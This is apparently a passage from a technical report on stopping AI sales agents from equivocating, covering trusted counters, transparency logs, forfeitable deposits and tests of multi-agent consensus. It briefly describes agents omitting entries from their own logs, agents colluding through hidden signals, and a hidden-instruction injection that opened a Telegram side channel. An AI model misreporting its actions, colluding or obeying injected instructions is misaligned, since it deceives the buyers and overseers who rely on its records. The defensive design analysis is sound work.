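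A log moves the risk of equivocation from the agent to the log's operator, but it also makes comparison easier. A buyer of licence 41 and a buyer of licence 12, who would otherwise have no message in common to compare, can catch a dishonest operator by comparing two 32-byte roots, without revealing what they bought.

Somebody still has to do the comparing. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, propose three ways for browsers to take part:

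- A browser returns to each website the certificates and log timestamps it has received under that site's name, and the site shares them with auditors.
- Browsers and auditors use websites as meeting points where they leave roots and collect those left by others.
- A browser reports directly to an auditor that its user trusts.

The arrangement is indirect to protect privacy. A browser that disclosed to strangers which certificates it had received would reveal which sites its user visits. The first method sends that information only to the site concerned, and the second shares roots instead of certificates. The draft expired in July 2018 without becoming a standard.

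Independent witnesses can compare roots before anyone relies on them. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new log extends the old one. C accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With five witnesses and four required signatures, any two accepted roots have at least three witnesses in common. A split view would therefore need three dishonest witnesses, and the sale can still continue with one witness offline. This prevents split views as long as C can find five witnesses that the seller doesn't control.

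Even if everyone sees the same log, it can contain both awards in different entries, just as a counter can certify them under different numbers. C, or someone working for C, has to read the whole log unless the operator arranges the tree by licence number so that licence 41 has only one place in it.

### Could the keeper of an agent's log show two histories?

Several recent proposals keep signed records of what AI agents do. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records an agent's actions on its user's own computer. It stores them in a Merkle tree, as Certificate Transparency does, and the agent can write to the log only through PunkGo. Recording an action typically takes no more than 1.3 milliseconds. When Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed a stored entry, the entry no longer matched the tree's original root.

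PunkGo protects users from their agents, but when the user is a seller, the buyer needs protection from that user. Someone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the database and build a new tree. Zhang explicitly says that PunkGo doesn't defend against this attack. The same person could prepare one tree for B and another for C. Zhang notes that exposing two histories takes at least two independent people who compare roots, or regular publication of the roots somewhere outside the computer. PunkGo can export signed roots, but it doesn't yet include a system for publishing or comparing them.

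*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a scheme that doesn't use a shared log. The software running an agent signs a hash of each output, so the agent never holds the key. In the strongest design, when one company's agent delegates work to another's, both companies sign a record of the handover. Someone who steals only the second company's key therefore can't fake the first company's authorisation. In a test across three Amazon data-centre zones, creating the records took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking them took 5.0.

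This design doesn't stop a double award by itself, because one parent record can have several valid children. The awards to B and C could both be children of the seller's instruction to sell licence 41, each with a complete and genuine history. Liu and Yu point out that limiting the number of children requires a signed limit and a verifier that keeps a record of the children it has received. If B and C each run their own verifier, each verifier receives only one child. To enforce the limit, B and C would need to share a verifier or exchange their verifiers' records.

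*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a ledger of interactions between agents in which both parties sign each record and each record contains the hash of the one before. To preserve privacy, the ledger stores only hashes of the content. Neither the seller nor B could later rewrite what they had agreed. But the seller could keep one chain with B and another with C, and someone would still have to compare them.

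A log can also mislead by leaving something out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent's signed log that passes every check and lists three emails with attachments sent outside the company. The company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email passes through, shows four from the agent's account. If someone outside the company held an earlier root or hash, the company couldn't rewrite the entries covered by that root or hash, but the fourth email would stay hidden because an entry that nobody wrote doesn't change any hash.

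Zhao cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain exposed none of them, but a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Buyers therefore gain more from a record kept by an outside service that handles the messages, such as a mail gateway or the signing service in Proof-Carrying Messages, than from stronger cryptography on the seller's own log.

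### Deposits that a second signature forfeits

Proof of guilt does little for C if the seller has disappeared with the money. *Liar, Liar, coins on fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) proposes making the speaker put up a deposit in Bitcoin first. The speaker then certifies its statements with "accountable assertions". If it certifies two conflicting statements, the pair reveals the secret key to its deposit, so no court or platform has to decide who was at fault.

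A simplified scheme based on Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature, shows how this can work. (Ruffing and colleagues use a different construction.) Let x be the seller's secret key and r a secret random number reserved for the slot. A hash function turns the message into a number e, and the signature contains

s = r + e·x

Before the sale, the seller publishes a value that fixes r without revealing it, so buyers can check that the signature uses the right r. B knows s and e but not r or x, and one equation isn't enough to find two unknowns. A second award for the same slot gives another equation with the same r. Subtracting one from the other gives

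x = (s_C − s_B) / (e_C − e_B)

With x = 13 and r = 20, an award to B with e = 3 gives s = 59, and an award to C with e = 5 gives s = 85. Anyone with both pairs of e and s can calculate (85 − 59)/(5 − 3) = 13, which is the secret key x. Real signatures use numbers with dozens of digits and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit.

The seller knows its own key, so it must not be able to withdraw the deposit alone before an agreed date. Otherwise it could take the money back just before committing the fraud.

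Ruffing and colleagues apply the idea to a customer who pays at several shops that can't check with one another at the time of sale. A customer who spends the same money twice succeeds at first but later loses the deposit. The seller of licence 41 is in the same position as this customer.

How large must the deposit be? Suppose B pays $60,000 and receives the licence, and the seller also collects $50,000 from C for the same licence. The fraud earns G = $50,000. Let p be the probability that someone finds both awards before the seller can withdraw the deposit D. If the seller keeps C's money even after discovery, the fraud loses money on average when

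p·D > G

If C gets the money back on discovery, the condition is p·D > (1 − p)·G.

| Chance of discovery in time | Deposit must exceed, if the seller keeps C's money | Deposit must exceed, if C gets a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $55,600 | $5,600 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $450,000 |

The calculation leaves out criminal penalties and damage to the seller's reputation, both of which would lower the required deposit. It also assumes only one victim. A $100,000 deposit won't deter a seller that can take $50,000 from each of ten buyers and keep the $500,000, even if discovery is certain. Without a counter, the agent can sign any number of awards, so the deposit has to cover the largest fraud the seller could commit before anyone notices.

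Deposits also cost honest sellers money. At 6% annual interest, locking up $100,000 for 30 days costs about $490. A longer period costs more, but if B and C first compare the seller's messages on day 40, a 30-day deposit has already been returned. The rules must also specify who receives a forfeited deposit. C is compensated only if the money goes to C, and a seller who could name a friend as the recipient would risk little.

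A deposit also makes accidental double signing expensive. The agent that reworded its award to B after a restart would cost the seller $100,000 without having cheated anyone. The seller therefore has its own reason to use a trusted counter, even if the buyers don't trust the device.

### Prevention and detection compared

| | Trusted counter with named slots | Signatures compared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
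| When C can safely pay | On receiving the certificate | Once a conflicting award would have come to light |
| Can C lose money? | Only if the device or the slot rules fail | Yes, if C pays before discovery |
| What others learn | Nothing, unless C shows them the certificate | At least that someone signed an award in that slot |
| Main costs | The device, and trust in its maker | Comparing or monitoring, and any deposit |
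| How it fails | Somebody resets or breaks into the device | The two versions never meet |

Whether detection is good enough depends mostly on whether the parties can undo the damage. If a lawyer still holds C's payment when the second award is discovered, the lawyer can return it and C has lost only time. If the agent has promised two buyers exclusive access to a trade secret and disclosed it to both, proving this later cannot make their access exclusive again.

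C can get most of the benefit of prevention by waiting. The sale rules could void any award that isn't in a public log and require the lawyer to hold C's payment for seven days after C's award appears there. If the log shows an earlier award to B, the lawyer returns the money. The rules must make the first logged award binding, because otherwise the seller could log a second one on day eight. C also needs assurance that B sees the same log, which the witnesses provide.

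Buyers can prove the violation without disclosing their names or prices if the agent signs the slot together with a randomly padded hash of each award. Two different signed hashes for licence 41 would then prove it. A public log would still show that somebody had bought licence 41, and when.

For a single exclusive licence, a counter is the better choice if C trusts the device, because C can pay at once. Also publishing the certificates in a log would guard against a reset device or a stolen key, because the log would bring the two conflicting certificates together and show that the device was no longer reliable. It wouldn't show whether the seller or a thief was responsible, so the rules of the sale should specify who compensates C in either case.

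## What changes when many agents and owners are involved

A trusted counter ties a message to a device, but licence 41 belongs to a company, which can run many agents. Suppose the seller has one agent for European customers and another for American ones, each with its own counter. The European agent certifies "licence 41 goes to B" in slot 7 of its counter, and the American agent certifies "licence 41 goes to C" in slot 7 of the other. The seller has now sold one licence twice without anyone resetting a counter or stealing a key, and both certificates pass every check.

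The formal guarantee permits this because it applies only to messages from the same sender. If the European agent is sender p and the American agent is sender q, then valid_p(7, m) and valid_q(7, m′) can both hold even when m and m′ differ. The buyers regard the seller as the sender, but in the formula each device is a separate sender. The rules have to define what p stands for before anyone can rely on the guarantee.

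### Who is the speaker?

Starting another agent costs almost nothing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. Security engineers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Douceur, who co-authored TrInc in 2009, described the attack in 2002.

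Reid and colleagues recommend registries that link every agent to its principal, so that others can see which agents have the same owner. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts. Nobody does this for agents that people run on their own computers, so such a registry would cover only some agents.

Honest sellers need a shared counter too. An operator may start ten copies of an agent on a busy day, or an agent may hand some of its customers to a sub-agent. Two copies can then promise licence 41 within the same second without knowing of each other. If they share a counter, it processes their requests one after the other, and only the first copy gets a valid award, which no copy can overwrite. The second can fetch the existing certificate and tell C that the licence is gone.

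However, a counter doesn't check whether the agent using it still has permission to sell. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Similarly, one of the seller's sub-agents could award licence 41 after the seller has withdrawn it from sale. The seller should protect itself by checking an agent's authority at every request to the counter. The sale notice should also bind the seller to whatever the named counter certifies, so that buyers are protected.

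### One counter per agent, per principal or per subject

The rules can assign a counter to each agent, to the seller as a whole, or to the thing for sale.

| | One per agent | One per principal | One per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| What C must know | Every agent that can speak for the seller, and its device | The seller's device | The device and counter for licence 41 |
| Who could keep the registry | The seller, whose list C can't verify | A marketplace or company register | Whoever publishes the sale notice, or the licence's issuer |
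| Does it prevent the double award? | No | Only if C sees the history or the slots have names | Yes |
| Added delay | None | A network trip, and a queue behind all the seller's agents | A network trip, and a queue behind other users of that device |
| How a dishonest seller could evade it | Start another agent | Set up another company | Sell the same right under another name |

With one counter per agent, C would have to check every agent the seller runs. If the seller lists ten, C can check ten counters but can't tell whether the seller runs an eleventh agent.

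If each principal has only one counter, the list shrinks to a single device. All the seller's agents then share one sequence of numbers, but one agent could still award the licence under number 7 and another could award it under number 8. Ownership is also hard to establish. Reid and colleagues discuss schemes that give each person at most one root credential, from which all their agents' identities derive. But one person can own several companies, and each company could register its own device.

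With one counter per subject, C doesn't need to know which agents the seller owns or how many there are. The sale notice names the counter for licence 41, and every agent, copy and subsidiary has to use it. The seller could still get around this by naming the subject differently to each buyer, offering B "licence 41" and C "exclusive French rights" to the same program, with a separate counter for each. Land registers deal with this by mapping every plot and rejecting overlapping entries. For software licences, the issuer would have to keep a comparable register.

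A shared counter adds some delay. If an agent in New York uses a device in London, about 5,600 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 56 milliseconds, because light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. Signing on a TrInc smartcard takes another 230 milliseconds. A buyer wouldn't notice this delay, because a language model often takes several seconds to write a message. But if 100 agents send requests at the same moment, they form a queue, and the last one waits 23 seconds for the card. The much faster cards described earlier would remove the queue, but they rely on shared secret keys, so an outside buyer couldn't check their certificates. Spreading the licences over several smartcards is simpler, and it also prevents one broken card from stopping every sale.

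A counter per subject is therefore the best choice for anything exclusive. A counter per principal suits statements about the company itself, such as its list price for the day. A counter per agent suits cases where the agent speaks only for itself, as when each machine in a group casts one vote.

### What a shared counter doesn't cover

Even with the right counter, the seller can certify the award to B and send C nothing. C might then keep $50,000 in reserve for weeks. When messages pass through several companies, it is also harder to tell who withheld one. If the seller says it told a broker and the broker never told C, either the seller or the broker may be at fault.

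Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign a record of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can join the records later. The seller's record might show a message to the broker at 2:00, while the broker's record shows none. That narrows the dispute to the link between them, but a signature proves only that a company vouches for its record, not that the event happened. Publishing certificates where C can look up the slot for licence 41 is better, because C then doesn't depend on anyone to forward the information.

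Relays can also change a message. A broker's agent that receives GRANT(licence 41, B) may tell C's agent that "B seems to be ahead on 41". Some relays reword messages on purpose. Reid and colleagues recommend a layer that paraphrases incoming text, because rewording may remove an instruction hidden in it. Rewording would also invalidate a certificate, since changing one character changes the hash. C can have both protections if an ordinary program checks the original certificate and the language model reads only the paraphrase. C should also require brokers to attach the original to any summary.

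An exact copy can still mislead if two companies use a word differently. Reid and colleagues mention fields labelled "deadline" and "authorised", and suggest defining such terms in the companies' agreement and having both agents acknowledge the terms before a deal becomes final. The acknowledgement has to restate the terms more precisely. If both agents repeat "payment by Friday", neither principal will notice that one means Friday in Tokyo and the other Friday in New York. "Payment by 17:00 UTC on 9 October 2026" would expose the difference.

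Private side conversations are harder to control when the seller has several agents, because the agent that makes an uncertified promise needn't be the one that issues certificates. An outsider can open a side channel too. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection, which let the attacker message it on Telegram. An operator can prevent this by letting its agents connect only to approved services. That protects an honest seller from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a dishonest seller from approving a side channel.

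#### Collusion between owners

Two owners who cooperate can each make one of two contradictory claims. For example, the seller certifies the award to B, while a broker working with the seller tells C that the seller has chosen C and asks for a deposit. Neither has equivocated, because each has told only one story. C is safe only if it demands the certificate from licence 41's counter and ignores brokers' claims.

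Bidders can also collude against the seller. If B and C agree in advance to bid $21,000 and $20,000, both can certify their bids and keep to them. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may reach such an arrangement without discussing it, by watching each other's prices, or may hide signals in their wording or bid amounts. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing software. The software didn't use language models and had no explicit communication channel.

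There is little research on collusion between AI agents. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) classified 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and the speed of the attack. Slow attacks on coordination between agents, shared tools and governance made up only 6.3% of the classifications, although Chu rates them among the most severe threats.

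Hidden common ownership also undermines votes. Three companies with trusted components can keep a joint register if at most one is dishonest. If one owner secretly controls two of the three, it has a majority even if each of its machines votes only once, consistently and with a perfect counter. The limit f therefore has to be based on the number of owners who might cheat, rather than the number of machines or agents.

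#### Buyers who don't check

A third buyer, D, may not know about the sale notice. If one of the seller's agents emails D to promise it licence 41, D may pay without asking for a certificate. B still has the only valid award, but D has lost its money.

Payment networks could protect such buyers by checking certificates. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise when an AI agent has made a purchase for a cardholder. Recognising the agent wouldn't reveal a double award, so the network would also have to look up the licence's counter and refuse payment from any buyer the certificate doesn't name.

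### Experiments on groups with faulty agents

Several research teams have tested how groups of language-model agents cope with faulty members. None of the four experiments below reports an attack in which a faulty agent sends different messages to different peers, and an experiment needs such an attack to measure the harm from equivocation.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another.

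If no agent were faulty, an ordinary program could solve this game in one round, for example by always choosing the lowest number received. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention possible saboteurs. Both models are small and date from 2025, so today's strongest models may well do better.

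Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one made success much rarer, mostly because groups ran out of time; they seldom stopped on an invalid result. Each faulty agent had to send everyone the same message and couldn't block or drop messages, so every agent in effect had a perfect counter and guaranteed delivery. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much damage equivocation would add, but it shows that preventing equivocation isn't enough to make such a group agree.

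#### Weighing answers by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score, which comes either from the agent's own estimate or from a small program that reads the model's internal activity. The agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour's score is higher, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

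In the main test, six of the seven agents were faulty, or "Byzantine". With the internal scores and every agent connected to every other, the number of agents with the right answer rose from one to seven, on both maths and safety questions. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, only two of the seven got the right answer. Each test used just ten questions, which the researchers had picked because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one didn't.

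Zheng and colleagues compare this result favourably with the classical limit, under which fewer than a third of the participants may be faulty, but the comparison is misleading. The classical limit allows for faulty participants that do anything, including equivocate (tell different peers different things). The "Byzantine" agents in this experiment were weaker models given the same instructions as the honest one. They made mistakes, but the design gave them no way to equivocate. Using the internal scores also requires each agent's owner to report them honestly.

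*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT with seven agents, one of which gave a weak model's answers and falsely claimed to be completely certain. On 30 common-sense questions, with all agents connected, the seven agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%.

Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent does the following in every round:

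1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores the answers it receives, and its own, for correctness.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest.

F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours an agent should be able to withstand. With this method, accuracy on the same 30 questions stayed at about 69.5%. Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test on competition maths, with four honest agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers. The honest agents could solve every problem alone. After six rounds, their accuracy was 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT.

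This paper's definition of an attacker includes sending inconsistent information to different neighbours. In the experiments, though, attackers only replayed a weak model's stored answers with false confidence, and the protocol had agents broadcast their answers. Lee and colleagues also prove that, in a sufficiently connected network, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high in its own judgement as the worst answer from a reliable agent. This would still hold if an attacker sent each agent a different answer, because each agent does its own scoring. But the proof doesn't ensure that the agents would agree if those answers were all plausible.

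#### Scoring by a committee

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents write answers and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores. It then selects the answer with the best combined score.

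On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Simulated versions of two voting rules, which accept one leader's answer if enough agents support it, scored 64 and 50. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were faulty, whereas the leader-based methods slowed down with each faulty leader.

In another test, Jo and Park added faulty evaluators to eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators. With seven, it chose a faulty worker's answer, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered the faulty ones. Honest evaluators often disagree widely, which makes it easier for faulty ones to shift the result. In the published example, honest evaluators gave the same correct answer scores from 19 to 100.

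Jo and Park consider agents that send different values to different peers, and rely on an existing reliable broadcast protocol to stop them. Their simulated attackers inserted advertisements, changed numbers and gave biased scores, but did not equivocate. The experiments therefore tested the scoring but not the defence against equivocation, which depends on the earlier protocol's proof.

| Experiment | Group | Could a faulty agent tell peers different things? |
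|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 8 honest agents, 1–4 faulty | No, the rules forbade it |
| CP-WBFT | 1 stronger model, 6 weaker ones | No, the design didn't provide for it |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 7 or 9 agents, 1–3 of them attackers | Allowed in the definition, but not tested |
| DecentLLMs | 8 honest evaluators, up to 7 faulty | Allowed in the definition, but not tested |

Researchers could easily adapt the number game to estimate how much a trusted counter could help. They could let a faulty agent send 12 to four honest agents and 31 to the other four, then compare the success rate with that of an otherwise identical game where the faulty agent must send all eight the same number. This game suits the purpose better than maths questions, because honest agents who receive different messages about a maths problem can still work out the same answer independently. The sale of licence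 41 is like the number game because C can't work out who won without a message.

### A deployment across three organisations

The seller and buyers B and C can combine these measures in a sale where they share rules but can't inspect one another's agents, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance. In this example, the seller runs three sales agents, and each buyer runs a purchasing agent and a separate payment program. Each company has one trusted device whose certificates anyone can check with a public key. A lawyer holds the payment until the transfer.

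First, the companies write a sale notice. It lists the device keys, the slots for the sale, the message formats and the deadlines, and defines terms such as "exclusive". It also sets the rules that the highest bid wins and that only certified messages are binding. All three companies sign the notice, and B and C compare their copies directly, so the seller can't give them different versions.

The sale then requires only four certificates:

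| Certified message | Who certifies it, and where | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| BID(licence 41, hash of amount and padding), once from B and once from C | Each bidder, in its own slot for this sale | The seller checks the device, slot and deadline |
| CLOSE(licence 41, list of bid hashes) | The seller, in the closing slot | B and C look for their own bids |
| GRANT(licence 41, B, $60,000) | The seller, in licence 41's own counter | The payment program, the lawyer and C |

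After the seller closes the bidding, B and C reveal their amounts and padding. Everyone can check these against the hashes and work out the winner. An ordinary program then prepares the award, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period in which people can stop a transaction. Because the slot works only once, this period has to come before the award. The seller's agent and B's agent therefore acknowledge the terms to each other, and staff at both companies have a day to object. During that day, the seller could tell each buyer that it is about to win, but neither pays until the certificate arrives.

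B's payment program checks that the certificate comes from the device in the notice, that licence 41's counter moved from 0 to 1, and that the text names B and the agreed price. It never reads emails or the agents' conversation. Even with a slow smartcard, the four certificates take less than a second of device time in total.

The table shows what this arrangement achieves if the devices work, the keys remain secret and the buyers perform their checks.

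| What someone might try | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the seller's agents award the licence to B and C | Impossible | Both need the same counter, which allows one award |
| The seller certifies different bid lists for B and C | Impossible | The closing slot holds one list |
| B changes its bid after seeing C's | Impossible | B's slot holds one hash, which fits only one amount |
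| The seller leaves out B's bid | Detectable | B sees that its hash is missing, but needs a receipt to prove that the bid arrived on time |
| The seller chooses the lower bid | Detectable | Anyone with the revealed bids can work out the winner |
| A broker misreports the award | Detectable | C compares the report with the certificate |
| The seller promises C the licence by telephone | Open | C's program won't pay, but C may spend money in other ways |
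| The seller lies to both buyers about what the licence covers | Open | Both receive the same false statement |
| B and C agree to bid low, or C secretly bids for the seller | Open | All the certificates are valid |
| D pays because of an email | Open | D never checks the counter |

B can get its receipt by sending the hash of its bid to the lawyer as well as to the seller. The lawyer learns nothing about the amount but can confirm when the hash arrived. B and C should compare certificates before the lawyer releases the money, so that they can discover a second award if the seller has since reset its device or someone has stolen its key.

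Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations test their agents together, because no single organisation can test the whole system. For this sale, the companies could rehearse with a worthless "licence 0". Two of the seller's agents would try to award it to different buyers at the same time, and the second attempt should fail. The testers would then send C's payment program a certificate from the wrong device, a certificate whose counter never moved, and an email claiming that C had won. The program should refuse to pay in all three cases.
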